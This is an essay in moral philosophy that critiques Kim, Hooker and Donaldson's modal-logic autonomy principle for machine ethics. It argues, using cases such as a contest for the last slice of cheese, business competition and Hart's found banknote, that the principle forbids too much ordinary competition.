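# Autonomy principles that forbid too much: when interfering with other people's plans is not wrong

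## What the autonomy principle says

In moral philosophy, a principle of autonomy is a rule that protects people's capacity to govern their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains being autonomous as living by reasons and motives of one's own, free of manipulation and distorting outside forces. Immanuel Kant and his followers hold that people owe one another respect because they have this capacity. Some moral theories turn that idea into a rule that I may act only on plans that are consistent with everyone else's.

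The rule appeals to people who distrust adding up welfare to decide what is right. If acting rightly meant only producing the largest total of welfare, harming one person in almost any way could be justified if enough people benefited. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) describes a company that testifies falsely against a manager and sends her to prison because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. Hooker and Kim were criticizing an earlier scheme for machine ethics that assigns numbers to duties and adds them up. If ten thousand people each gain one unit from the manager's imprisonment, the scheme must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to get the right answer. If only one shareholder gains, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim saw no reason why her autonomy should be worth thousands of times more just because more people would profit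 from violating it.

A flat ban allows no sliding scale and no weighing, even when the interference looks innocent, so much depends on its exact wording. *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), by Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker of Carnegie Mellon University and Thomas Donaldson of the University of Pennsylvania, states the principle with unusual precision, using the notation of modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity).

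### Action plans

The principle compares plans, in a technical sense of the word. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, first distinguishes acting from merely behaving. Hiccuping is mere behavior, because it has causes but is not done for a reason. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action, because the person can give a reason for it. The reason can be bad, as long as it is coherent enough to explain the choice.

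Agents act for reasons, so a decision to act is a decision to act *if* the reasons apply. An action plan is a conditional decision of this kind. It is written C(a) ⇒ A(a), which is read as "if conditions C hold for agent a, then a will do A." The arrow means that a takes C to justify A, not that C logically implies A.

Hooker and Kim give the example of a shoplifter who plans to steal a new watch if he would like one and can get away with stealing it. They require these conditions to be jointly sufficient in his own reasoning, meaning that he has decided to steal whenever both hold. Each condition must also be necessary, so that he is no longer committed to stealing if either one is missing. A thief who adds the condition that no shop employee will lose a job over the theft has a different plan.

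The conditions must also be the most general ones that the agent takes as justifying the act. Suppose an ambulance driver, stuck in traffic and late for an appointment with her boss, switches on the siren although there is no emergency. If she would do the same when late to collect her children from day care, her real condition is that it is important to be on time and she will be late without the siren, even if she describes her plan as one about bosses and heavy traffic. In symbols, if C ⇒ A is her plan, and C′ is strictly narrower than C (C′ implies C, but C does not imply C′), then C′ ⇒ A is not her plan.

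Without this requirement, people could make nearly any act pass a moral test by describing it narrowly enough. But applying it takes a good deal of judgement. Hooker and Kim rely on a human to identify the most general plan, and two honest observers could describe the same driver's reasons at different levels of generality. The difference matters because Kim and colleagues say that whether coercion violates autonomy can depend on precisely how one formulates the plans.

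A wish does not count as a plan either. Hooker and Kim discuss a patient who refuses to take a medicine on time, and a monitoring system that reports the refusal to a supervisor against the patient's wishes. They say the report by itself does not violate the patient's autonomy, because it does not prevent anything the patient has decided to do. This notion of autonomy is much narrower than the one in the encyclopedia.

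### The 2021 test

Kim and colleagues' autonomy principle forbids an agent from adopting a plan if the agent is rationally compelled to believe that the plan is "inconsistent with an ethical action plan of another agent", unless there is informed consent. Hooker had earlier stated the principle in nearly the same words, but without the exception for consent.

They then define consistency. Agent a's plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) is consistent with agent b's plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b) when

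◇P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

The symbols mean the following:

- P(S): it is physically possible for S to be true.
- ◇S: the agent can rationally believe S.
- □S: the agent is rationally constrained to believe S, so that denying S would be irrational.
- ∧, ∨ and ¬: "and", "or" and "not".

Both ◇ and □ concern the beliefs of a, the agent whose plan is being tested, and each has a small a attached in the published formula. As usual, a can rationally believe S exactly when rationality does not require a to deny S, or ◇S ≡ ¬□¬S.

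So a's plan passes if a can rationally believe that both actions could happen. It also passes if a can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together, because ¬□P(C(a) ∧ C′(b)) is equivalent to ◇¬P(C(a) ∧ C′(b)). Plans whose conditions exclude each other never apply at the same time, even if the actions would conflict.

The part of the formula about reasons is easy to misread. It concerns whether the two agents' reasons *can* hold together. In the critical commentary *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, the philosopher Fritz McDonald (2022) takes it to allow actions so long as the agents have different reasons. That reading would allow almost everything. A burglar and a householder have different reasons for what they do on a given night, and both sets of reasons can apply at once. McDonald also paraphrases the principle as requiring consistency with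 the plans of any other agent. This omits the word "ethical" and the exception for consent, which makes the principle broader than the original.

It helps to negate the formula and look at what a violation consists of:

□P(C(a) ∧ C′(b)) ∧ □¬P(A(a) ∧ A′(b))

That is, a must believe that both sets of reasons could apply and that the two actions could not both take place. The condition on actions is hard to meet. If a can rationally believe that both actions might take place, however improbably, there is no violation, so someone who blocks another person's plan through an unforeseeable accident has not violated the principle. The condition on reasons is easy to meet, since the reasons only have to be capable of applying together, even if they don't actually do so.

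### The 2018 version

Hooker and Kim had earlier used a different relation between the two actions. They wrote A(a) ↪ ¬A′(b) for "a's action interferes with b's action". They stated the rule for a whole set of other agents at once, a version called joint autonomy, but for a single other agent a violation comes to this:

□P(C(a) ∧ C′(b)) ∧ □(A(a) ↪ ¬A′(b))

The condition on reasons is the same as in 2021. Only the condition on actions has changed, from "a's action interferes with b's" to "the two actions cannot both take place".

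Interference is a one-way relation. Suppose Ann leaves her car across Ben's driveway whenever the street is full, and Ben drives out whenever he has to get to work. Ann interferes with Ben, but it would be odd to say that Ben interferes with Ann's parking by wanting to leave his own house. Hooker and Kim made the relation one-way for this reason. In their case, a bystander pulls a pedestrian back off the street, and they did not want to count the pedestrian's crossing as interference with the bystander's pulling.

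Joint impossibility is symmetric. Ann's car cannot stay where it is while Ben drives through the same spot, so under the 2021 test, each of their plans conflicts with the other.

Under the 2021 principle, Ben does not violate Ann's autonomy, because the word "ethical" limits protection to plans that pass all of Kim and colleagues' tests. They hold that an unethical plan is strictly speaking not an action plan at all, because it lacks a coherent set of reasons, so interfering with it violates nobody's autonomy. If Ann could have parked around the corner with little inconvenience, her plan fails because it does more harm than an available alternative, and Ben may disregard it. The 2018 paper had a similar exclusion and a second basis for distinguishing the blocker from the person blocked, but in 2021 the exclusion is the only basis.

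The remaining support fails when two incompatible plans are otherwise faultless, because the principle does not settle which one may go ahead. Kim and colleagues call a plan unethical if it violates one of their other two principles, or if it interferes with a plan that does not violate one of these, "and so on recursively". Read literally, this means each plan makes the other unethical. But the principle does not protect unethical plans from interference, so neither plan makes the other unethical after all, and the reasoning starts over.

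The 2021 version does have an advantage. Hooker and Kim left interference unanalysed and assumed it was clear enough for practical purposes. Whether two actions are physically compatible is a question of fact, and the authors wanted a test that could be settled by checking the facts.

### The other two tests

The *generalization principle* requires that the agent can rationally believe the plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons acted on it:

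◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ∀x means "for every agent x". The watch thief fails, because if everyone stole when they could get away with it, shops would install security measures and he could no longer get away with it. The *utilitarian principle* requires the agent to choose an available plan that passes the other tests and that the agent can rationally believe yields at least as much total expected welfare as any other such plan. Driving into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap fails where other drivers do not expect it, but may pass where they expect it and make allowances.

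These definitions are circular, since the alternatives in the utilitarian comparison depend on the autonomy principle, and the plans that the principle protects depend on the comparison. This does no harm in simple cases, but it means that the tests cannot always be run one at a time.

Kim and colleagues present all three tests as necessary conditions for an ethical plan. They do not claim that the list is complete, and in their preprint, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), they add that the three may not be sufficient even together. If the autonomy principle is too permissive, another test may still rule out the wrong acts it allows, but if it is too restrictive, no other test can restore the acts it wrongly forbids. A plan that fails the principle is ruled out whatever good it would have done, because the principle is not a pro tanto duty,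 one that always counts but that other duties can outweigh.

The authors had in mind machines that run on explicit if-then rules, which have the same form as action plans. Ethical theory supplies the formula, and observation supplies the facts that make it true or false, such as how shopkeepers would respond to widespread theft. In their ambulance and driving examples, when the vehicle drives itself, agent a is the designer of the software, and they do not hold the machine responsible. But the formula is not specific to software, and most of their examples concern people in shops and on streets. They only sketch a defense of the principle, arguing that anyone who violates another's autonomy thereby endorses the violation of his own.

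### Thwarting, wronging and paternalism

Under the autonomy principle, it is always impermissible to knowingly adopt a plan that must thwart another person's ethical plan without their consent. The principle closely links thwarting someone, which means making their plan fail, with wronging them, which means failing in a duty owed to that particular person. A woman who turns down a marriage proposal may wreck plans that the other person has built up over years, but she wrongs nobody. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend, though perhaps without making any of the friend's plans fail. McDonald objects to the link between thwarting and wronging because he thinks people often thwart one another's plans without doing anything wrong.

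Coercion is narrower than thwarting. It ordinarily means force or the threat of force, and Manchester University's teaching slides, *Principle of Autonomy*, use it in this sense. Kim and colleagues use the word slightly more broadly, and count giving a consenting test subject a drug that turns out to be harmful as coercion. On their account, coercion does not violate autonomy if it is consistent with what the coerced person has decided to do.

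The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because of a belief that it will benefit them. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example. Paternalism does not require force. A doctor who lies to a patient about a diagnosis to spare him distress is also being paternalistic. The definition leaves open whether such acts are ever justified.

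Interference is the hard part of that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether a wife limits her husband's liberty or autonomy when she hides her sleeping pills because he may be suicidal. Under the autonomy principle, the question becomes the more definite one of whether he has an ethical plan that hiding the pills must defeat. That may not be the right question, and the principle needs testing on cases of paternalism, both towards people who do not know the danger they are in and towards people who know it and choose it anyway. The other cases to test are competition for something that only one person can have, self-defence and the defence of others, interference to which someone has consented, and conduct that only risks harm, or causes it by omission or at a distance.

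## Ordinary competition: the last slice of cheese

In McDonald's counterexample, two guests at a wine and cheese party each want the last slice of brie. One reaches the table first and takes it. McDonald thinks the first guest has thwarted the other's plan without doing anything wrong, so a principle that forbids taking the slice is too restrictive.

The case needs a small correction before it can count against Kim and colleagues. Wanting the cheese is not yet an action plan, and the taker must know enough about the other guest's plan to be compelled to believe in the conflict. So suppose that both guests have decided to take the slice and can see each other coming. Call the faster one Ann (a) and the slower one Ben (b). On the simplest description, each of them has the plan "if I want the last slice, I will take it." With W(x) for "x wants the last slice" and T(x) for "x takes it", Ann's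 plan is consistent with Ben's when

◇P(T(a) ∧ T(b)) ∨ ¬□P(W(a) ∧ W(b))

Ann can't rationally believe that both could take the slice, because there is only one. (If they cut it in half, they are acting on a different plan.) She also can't rationally believe that they could never both want it, because they both want it now. So Ann fails the test. The formula stays the same when a and b are swapped, so Ben fails too, and neither may take the slice.

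McDonald's misreading of the second part of the test makes no difference here, because the guests have the same reason and it can apply to both at once. The 2018 version does not help either. Hooker and Kim's one-way relation of interference would, if anything, put the blame on Ann alone, because the slower guest interferes with nobody.

### Whether Ben's plan is ethical

McDonald's paraphrase leaves out two qualifications, about ethical plans and consent, that might still rescue the principle. If Ben's plan failed to meet either one, Ann could ignore it.

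Ben's plan passes the generalization principle, because hosts would go on serving cheese if everyone who wanted the last slice took it. The formula only requires that everyone could have the plan while Ben wants the slice and takes it, which could happen if nobody else wanted it. On a stricter reading, everyone who wants the slice would have to succeed in taking it, and the principle would then forbid the scramble by itself.

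The utilitarian principle is more useful. If Ben has already eaten six slices and Ann has had none, he can't rationally believe that his eating the seventh does the most good, so his plan fails the test and Ann may take the cheese. But the principle favours the hungrier guest, whoever is faster. If Ann has eaten the six slices and gets there first, her own plan fails. Most people would call her greedy, but few would say she had wronged Ben.

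When neither guest knows who would enjoy the slice more, each can rationally believe that eating it will do at least as much good as leaving it for the other. Perhaps sharing it would do even more good, but many things that people compete for can't be shared. The only fault in the two plans is then that they conflict. Because the definition of an unethical plan is circular in exactly this situation, restricting the principle to ethical plans does not solve the problem.

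### What Ben really planned

A better reply is that Ben plans to take the slice only if he wants it and it is still there. Hooker and Kim require a plan to list every condition that the agent treats as necessary, and Ben won't reach for a slice that Ann has already eaten. Kim and colleagues use the same kind of condition in their example of a pedestrian who plans to cross the street if no cars are coming. A bystander who pulls him out of the path of a car does not act against his plan.

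Suppose then that Ben will take the slice if he wants it and gets there first. Write F(x) for "x gets there first", and give Ann the same condition. For Ann to violate Ben's autonomy, it would now have to be true that

□P(W(a) ∧ F(a) ∧ W(b) ∧ F(b))

This is false, because two people can't both be first. Ann may take the slice, which is the right answer.

Both plans need the condition, though. If only Ben's has it, Ann still fails, because he could get there first while she wants the slice, and her plan would have her snatch it before he could take it. That result seems fair. But if only Ann's plan has the condition, she also fails, because she could get there first and want the slice while Ben wants it too. Unless something else is wrong with his plan, a guest who ignores who came first can keep a more considerate guest from taking the cheese, so people's plans restrict others more when they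 are less willing to give way.

Ben could also be planning to take the slice if he wants it and nobody stops him. Whether Ann then passes the test depends on how one reads the formula. If the conditions are just a list of facts, she still fails, because her reason and his can apply together: Ann might want the slice but trip over the rug, so that nobody stops Ben. A defender could answer that Ann has decided to take the slice whenever she wants it, and that the test should hold her decision fixed. Ann then stops Ben whenever her reason applies, so their reasons can never apply together and she passes.

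Hooker and Kim treat consent in much this way. If a patient has agreed to lose certain privileges when he skips his medicine, his plan to use them already excludes times when he has skipped it. Adding the condition "if nobody stops me" to a plan creates the same kind of exclusion, even for people who have agreed to nothing.

But it excuses almost anyone. Suppose a bully at the party doesn't care for cheese but enjoys seeing people disappointed. He blocks anyone about to take the last slice whenever doing so would amuse him. If Ben plans to take the slice provided he wants it, the bully violates his autonomy. The bully also violates it if Ben plans to take the slice provided he gets there first, because Ben can reach the table first and still be blocked. But if Ben plans to take the slice unless somebody stops him, and the test holds the bully's decision fixed, the bully passes for the same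 reason as Ann. A mugger would also pass if his victim planned to walk home with her wallet unless somebody took it.

The utilitarian principle might still condemn the bully, since his fun is probably worth less than Ben's cheese. But if twenty guests find the blocking funny enough, their amusement outweighs Ben's loss and the principle permits it, which a separate principle of autonomy should prevent.

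Of the three wordings, only "if I get there first" lets the principle permit what Ann does and still forbid what the bully does. But Ben's plan may not contain that condition. If Ann got to the table first and stood there talking, Ben would probably take the slice anyway, so his real condition is that the slice is still there when he reaches for it. Two people can reach for the same slice at the same moment, so if both plans contain this condition, Ann's and Ben's reasons can apply together and the conflict returns.

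The same problem arises whenever two people want something that only one can have. Each can pass the test only if their plans contain a condition that just one of them can meet. Getting there first is such a condition, but so is being the older or taller guest, and the autonomy principle doesn't favour any of these over the others. The guests also can't each choose their own condition. If Ann plans to take the slice if she is first and Ben plans to take it if he is hungrier, both conditions can hold, in which case both guests fail the test. They need to follow the same rule, which at a party comes from custom.

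### Contests with a referee, and trade

Some competition passes the test easily because an institution provides the rule. Two candidates for one post can each plan to accept it if the examiners offer it to them. The examiners will make only one offer, so the plans never conflict. Similarly, two shopkeepers can each plan to sell a customer a coat if she chooses their shop. McDonald's objection applies best to scrambles where no one decides who wins, such as those for the last parking space or the last free seat on a train.

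Business competition can ruin people without any such scramble. In *Libertarianism, Utility, and Economic Competition*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2006) describes a man whose business employs scribes to copy books by hand. A richer rival sets up a printing press and immediately destroys the business. Wolff points out that the owner could have lost just as much if the rival had burned down his premises, or if an employee had stolen the year's takings.

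The autonomy principle distinguishes the printer from the arsonist if the owner's plan is simply to copy books by hand. He can physically keep copying after a printer opens in the same town, even if it no longer pays, but he can't copy books in a building that has burned down. But if his plan is to earn his living by copying, and the printer is certain that the town will support only one of them, the printer fails the test too. Oddly, whether the printer may open his press depends on whether the other man planned to copy books or to live off copying them.

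A rule of "first come, first served" would not settle the matter in the printer's favour, because the scribes' employer was in the book trade first. Wolff observes that if the first person to work a piece of land may keep others off it, we could equally give the first person to make a kind of product the sole right to make it. That would be a monopoly, and an economy can be run that way. The historian Christopher Hill, whom Wolff cites, notes that England was said to have 700 monopolies in 1621, on goods from bricks to mousetraps. So people who agree that whoever is first should have priority must still decide what that person has to be first at.

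### Consent to losing

The exception for consent could also keep the principle from forbidding ordinary competition. Kim and colleagues allow implied as well as informed consent, and they treat consenting to a risk of interference as equivalent to making that risk a condition of one's plan. A chess player plans to win, and her opponent tries to stop her, but he doesn't wrong her because she agreed to play.

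The advantage of consent over "if nobody stops me" is that consent has limits. The chess player has agreed to lose her queen to a legal move, but not to have her opponent tip over the board. Similarly, the party guests know how parties work, so perhaps by coming they accept that someone faster may get the last slice, but not that a bully may block the table.

But many people compete without having joined a contest. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1955), in *Existe-t-il des droits naturels ?*, the French translation of his essay "Are There Any Natural Rights?", imagines two people walking together who both see a ten-dollar note in the road some twenty metres ahead, with no sign of whose it is. Neither has a duty to let the other pick it up. They have not entered a race or accepted any rules, and a moment earlier they did not know that there was anything to compete for. Saying that everybody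 who walks down a street consents to losing such races would make consent another name for the judgement that the loser has no complaint, because it would no longer refer to anything that the person has done.

The same goes for the owner of the copying business. He may have accepted competition from other copyists when he opened, but he need not have foreseen the press. Accepting a risk is also not enough to give up one's protection against it. In Wolff's example, someone knowingly moves to a high-crime area because houses there are cheaper. She took the risk of burglary, but she still has a right not to be burgled. So willingness to run a risk does not explain why people have rights against theft but not against competition.

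Hooker and Kim make the reply even harder to use by adding the requirement that consent counts only if the person had realistic alternatives to giving it. A chess player can choose not to play, but most people who apply for jobs have to earn a living, and every way of doing so puts them in competition with somebody.

### Claims and liberties

Hart uses the banknote to separate two senses of "a right". In the first, which lawyers call a liberty, my having a right to do something means only that I have no duty not to do it. In the second, which philosophers usually call a claim, my having a right means that somebody else has a duty to me. Each walker has a liberty to pick up the note, but neither has a claim that the other leave it alone. They do have claims against each other about how they compete for it, such as a claim not to be killed or injured.

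This explains why nobody is wronged at the party. Ann and Ben each have a liberty to take the slice, and liberties can conflict without anyone doing wrong. Ben had no claim to succeed, so Ann didn't deprive him of anything she owed him. Once the slice is on her plate, she probably does have a claim to it. A rule about who came first may belong here, because such a rule determines when a liberty becomes a claim.

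The autonomy principle does not allow mere liberties of this kind. If Ben has an ethical plan to take the slice, everyone who knows of it has a duty not to adopt a plan that would necessarily defeat his, which gives him something very like a claim. If Ann has an ethical plan to take it too, each has such a claim against the other, and they can respect both claims only by leaving the slice on the plate.

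A principle can protect choice strongly without forbidding ordinary competition. Hart argues that if there are any moral rights at all, every adult capable of choice has a right that others not coerce or restrain him, except to prevent coercion or restraint. That is close to the protection the autonomy principle is meant to provide. But he adds in a footnote that competition is neither coercion nor restraint, even when scarcity means that one person's satisfaction frustrates another's. By restraint he means action designed to make it impossible for someone to exercise his choice.

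Purpose separates Ann from the bully. She wants to eat the cheese and would be just as happy if Ben had never come, while the bully's whole aim is to stop him. But purpose doesn't always give a clear answer. A guest might take the last slice only so that Ben can't have it. By Hart's definition this looks like restraint, yet many people would call the guest spiteful and deny that he had violated anybody's rights. Hart also concedes that in extreme scarcity the distinction between competition and coercion would not be worth drawing, but the cheese case is far from extreme scarcity.

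People have claims against theft but only liberties in a competition. John Stuart Mill's explanation in *On Liberty* (1859) is that competition does more good than harm. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination, he says, benefits from the wasted effort and disappointment of others. But it is better for everyone if people pursue their aims without being deterred by this, and so "society admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared that kind of suffering. Mill thinks society should step in only when people succeed by means that it is against the general interest to allow, namely fraud, treachery and force, which rules out the bully if he uses force.

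Mill defends free trade on the same grounds. Selling goods affects other people, so he counts it as a social act that society may in principle control, and governments used to fix prices and regulate manufacture. But he thinks experience has shown that goods are cheaper and better when sellers are free and buyers are equally free to go elsewhere. He says this argument rests on different grounds from his principle of individual liberty.

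A theory that relies on rights alone can't use this answer. Wolff makes this point against libertarians who hold that nobody may ever violate a natural right, whatever the consequences. They can't defend competition just by appealing to liberty, because nobody has a liberty to violate rights, and whether competition violates rights is the point in dispute. They could include a right to compete in their list of basic rights and leave out any right to protection from competitors. Wolff admits that he can't refute this, but he thinks it covertly relies on the good results of markets. Adding an exemption for fair competition to the autonomy principle would raise the same suspicion.

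Kim and colleagues are better placed than those libertarians because they also have a utilitarian principle. But that principle can't justify a plan that has failed the autonomy test, and it applies to one action at a time, while Mill's argument is about a general practice. Suppose the candidate who comes second in an examination needs the job far more than the winner does. The winner might do more good on this occasion by turning it down, but she does not wrong the other candidate by accepting. To use Mill's reason, Kim and colleagues would have to let the results of a whole practice determine which plans deserve protection, but their argument for the autonomy principle does not mention results.

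## How strong a ban the arguments support

The autonomy principle rests on an argument about consistency. Kim and colleagues give this argument only one short paragraph, but it determines how much the principle can reasonably forbid. If it proves that thwarting an ethical plan is always irrational, then nobody may take the last slice of brie when someone else plans to eat it, odd as that sounds. The ban should be weaker if the argument proves something weaker.

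### Endorsing one's own defeat

Suppose Ann thwarts one of Ben's plans for certain reasons. The 2021 argument then runs as follows:

1. Ben could conceivably have the same reasons to thwart a plan of Ann's.
2. Reasons hold for anyone. If Ann takes hers to justify what she does, she must take them to justify the same act by anybody to whom they apply.
3. So Ann endorses Ben's thwarting her whenever he has those reasons.
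4. But Ann has decided to carry out her plan. By endorsing its defeat she decides not to do what she decides to do, which is a contradiction.

Kim and colleagues conclude that an agent must not interfere with other people's plans. Hooker adds that an agent who does interfere has no coherent reasons for it, and that her conduct is mere behaviour rather than an action.

That Ben could have the same reasons is hard to deny, since the argument only needs a conceivable case. It is also plausible that reasons hold for anyone. If getting to the table first justifies Ann's taking the slice, it would have justified Ben's taking it if he had been faster. But this requirement rules out very little by itself. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare built a moral theory on a similar requirement. Michael Smith recounts in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025) that Hare accepted early in his career that some people could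 imagine themselves in everyone's position and still endorse universal rules that he, as a utilitarian, rejected. Hare called these people fanatics, a label Smith thinks he had no right to use. A mugger is consistent in the same way if he sincerely agrees that anyone short of money may mug him too.

The real trouble is in getting from what Ann endorses to what she decides. Consider a chess player who plans to win because she enjoys winning. Her opponent enjoys it too, so she must accept that he is justified in trying to beat her. She does accept this, and she would probably be annoyed if he let her win. She may even think that he ought to play the strongest move he can find. None of this commits her to losing. Write S for "she wins" and D(S) for "she decides that S." A contradiction would require

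D(S) ∧ D(¬S)

but all that follows from the universality of reason is that her opponent *may* try to bring about ¬S, or at most that he should. And if someone asks why she took his queen, she can easily explain it, so by Hooker's own standard she has acted.

Hooker and Kim state the universality of reason more strongly. They hold that each choice for oneself is a choice for all agents, so whoever lies for convenience decides that everyone should lie when it is convenient. Even on this reading, the chess player decides only that both players should try to win, not that both should succeed.

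Suppose, though, that endorsing something did amount to deciding on it. Ann could then avoid the contradiction by changing her plan. If R(b) stands for Ben's having the reasons in question, she can replace C(a) ⇒ A(a) with

C(a) ∧ ¬R(b) ⇒ A(a)

Her plan is then to do A if C holds and Ben has no such reasons to stop her. She can now endorse his stopping her without contradicting her own decision. So even on this generous reading, the argument shows only that people must allow in their own plans for being treated in the ways they are prepared to treat others.

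The authors could reply that chess is an unfair test because the players have consented, so the player's real plan is to win *unless her opponent outplays her*. This reply works for chess, but it uses the same device that got Ann out of her contradiction, and anyone who accepts the treatment he gives others can use it too.

A better reply could draw on the principle of implied consent in Hooker's 2018 paper. A person implicitly consents to an interference if we are rationally required to attribute to her an intention to interfere with the same plan in the same circumstances. The consent must also be a coherent action plan in itself. Hooker introduced the principle to deal with restraining wrongdoers, but it seems to suit competition better. The chess player would take her opponent's queen if their positions were reversed, so she consents to losing hers. Ben would have taken the brie if he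 had been faster, so he consents to Ann's taking it, even though he has never agreed to anything. The same reasoning applies to Hart's two walkers and the banknote.

This reply undermines the argument it is meant to save. When Ann thwarts Ben, the universality of reason commits her to endorsing his doing the same to her. By the principle of implied consent, she has thereby consented to it. So Ben would not be violating her autonomy, and she has not endorsed any violation of it. The argument now depends on whether her consent is coherent. It can't rest on the claim that thwarting people is incoherent, since that is what it is meant to prove. There is another reason to call the watch thief's consent incoherent, because his plan fails the generalization principle, but there seems to be none for Ann and the chess player. The argument therefore supports only a ban on doing to others what one could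 not coherently accept from them, which is a sensible rule but a much weaker one.

### A set of rules for everybody

Hooker and Kim's 2018 argument does not require anyone to decide on her own defeat:

1. Because reasons hold for anyone, each agent who chooses a plan legislates for all agents.
2. A set of rules for all agents is rational only if the rules are compatible, meaning that none of them can interfere with another.
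3. Someone whose plan interferes with other people's plans makes the set incompatible.
4. So adopting such a plan is irrational, and therefore unethical.

It is not clear whose set of rules this is. If Ann legislates for everyone, she lays down her own plan in general form, that whoever wants the last slice and gets there first will take it. The generalization principle already tests whether she can coherently do that. Ben laid down a different rule. Their plans can be incompatible without either person being irrational, just as two people can hold incompatible beliefs about tomorrow's weather without either being irrational, though at least one of them is wrong. Hooker and Kim would have to add that Ann must adopt Ben's rule as well as her own. If Ben's plan is ethical, perhaps she must accept that his reasons justify his trying, but that is different from deciding that he will succeed.

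The argument also needs too strong a sense of "compatible". A set of rules is defective if people can't follow all of them, as when one rule requires guests to sit and another requires them to stand. But an auctioneer can tell everyone in the room to keep bidding until the price exceeds what the painting is worth to them. Everyone can follow this instruction, though only one of them can get the painting, and the instruction isn't irrational. Hooker and Kim go further and require that no one's plan be able to interfere with anyone else's.

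Even if we grant all this, the argument does not establish who should give way. Ann's plan to park across Ben's driveway is incompatible with his plan to drive out, and removing either plan would make the set compatible again. The argument does not support the one-way relation by which Ann is to blame under the 2018 principle, and it fits the symmetric test of 2021 better.

### Protecting what every agent needs

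Other philosophers in the same broadly Kantian tradition, such as the American Alan Gewirth in *Reason and Morality* (1978), also start from what it is to be an agent but argue for protecting much less than every plan. Hooker cites Gewirth's book for its argument that it is irrational to deny that people of another race are agents, but the book's main conclusion bears more directly on what respect for agents requires.

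Gewirth derives rights from what anyone who acts for a purpose must accept. An agent considers her purpose good enough to pursue, and she could not pursue it, or any other purpose, without freedom and well-being. Freedom means controlling what one does by one's own unforced choice, and well-being means having the abilities and conditions that successful action requires, starting with life and health. So she must regard both as necessary goods and, Gewirth argues, must claim a right to them. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent with purposes, so she must grant the same right to every other such agent. The resulting principle, which he calls the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires us to act in accordance with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as our own.

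Gewirth, like Kim and colleagues, relies on the idea that reasons hold for anyone, but he applies it to the ability to act, which every agent needs whatever her goals are. The chess player can easily plan to win unless her opponent outplays her, but it would be much stranger for her to treat her ability to act as optional.

This gives the right answer about the brie, since Ben has as much freedom and well-being without it as he had before. Other cases are less clear. Gewirth's idea of well-being includes a person's ability to keep fulfilling his purposes at the same level, and he condemns theft and lying on that basis. The man whose scribes lost their work to the printing press might say that he has lost this ability too. So a principle that protects only the needs of agency may still forbid ruining some plans.

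The most disputed step in Gewirth's argument is the move from needing something to having a right to it. A ruthless agent could agree that everyone needs freedom and well-being, and conclude that everyone will have to fight for them. She would then be claiming only a liberty in Hart's sense, which imposes no duty on anyone else. If she extended this liberty to everybody, people would be permitted to interfere with each other in pursuit of their own freedom and well-being.

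The British philosopher Onora O'Neill puts less weight on needs. She has reconstructed the reasoning behind Hooker and Kim's generalization principle, and they praise that work, but she has also proposed a test of consent that they do not use. In her essay "Between Consenting Adults" (1985), she asks whether the other person *could* consent to the way we are treating her. O'Neill doesn't think actual consent is enough, because people often consent out of ignorance or under pressure. False promises fail her test because the victim can't agree to a deception without seeing through it, and coercion fails because it gives the victim no chance to refuse.

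In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), O'Neill applies a related test to principles by asking whether everyone could adopt them. Not everyone could adopt a principle of injuring others, because the injuries would leave some people unable to act on it. The test does not require that everyone could succeed. The loser at chess acts on the same principle as the winner, and the slower guest at the party acts on the same principle as the faster one.

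If O'Neill's consent test requires that Ben be able to stop Ann by refusing his consent, she fails it in the brie case, because he can't. The most natural answer is that the test concerns only people whom the agent uses for her purpose. Ann needs nothing from Ben, whereas the false promiser needs his victim's trust. The bully does need Ben, because he wants somebody to disappoint. Ben could hardly agree to be used that way, since if he didn't mind, the bully would have nothing to enjoy. Read this way, the test separates Ann from the bully without relying on how Ben happened to word his plan.

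### Not interfering, and helping

Smith derives a duty that sounds closer to the autonomy principle. He begins with Bernard Williams's view that people have reason to do whatever they would want to do if they made no factual errors and were not confused about means and ends. On that view, no basic desire is irrational in itself. Smith thinks the view contradicts itself once we say what an ideal agent would be like.

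Smith defines an agent as a being that has the capacities to know what the world is like and to realize its desires in it. An ideal agent has and exercises both capacities fully and *robustly*, meaning that she would still do so if things were somewhat different. If she is thinking clearly today only because she happened not to want to deceive herself yesterday, she is thinking clearly by luck. To be robust, she must have a basic desire to keep her capacities and a basic desire not to interfere with her own later use of them, and she must have both simply because she is ideal.

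She is vulnerable to other people in the same way. They can deceive and obstruct her, and she may have needed their help to develop her capacities at all, so their goodwill toward her can't be a matter of luck. Smith concludes that ideal agents exist only in the company of other ideal agents, who all want every agent to have these capacities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Since we have reason to do what our ideal counterparts would want us to do, each of us has moral reasons to help others have these capacities and not to interfere with their use. We also have ordinary reasons to do as we like.

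One objection is that ideal agents seem to need good will only from people who could affect them, so it is unclear why they should care about all agents. Ryan Davis discusses this objection to earlier versions of Smith's argument in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (*Law, Ethics and Philosophy*, 2016). He replies on Smith's behalf that it would be arbitrary to care about some agents and not others who are just like them. He adds that anyone's capacities could in principle come to depend on anyone else, so agents who care only about their neighbours are less secure, and therefore less ideal, than agents who care about everyone.

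The point about security is weaker than it looks, because although I am safer among people who care about everyone, *my* caring about strangers does not protect me from them. Like the 2018 argument, it does not show that each agent must will what would be good for a whole set of agents. The charge of arbitrariness has to show that. The charge is more persuasive here than it was against Ann, because it concerns capacities that all agents share. Davis says the issue deserves more attention than he gives it.

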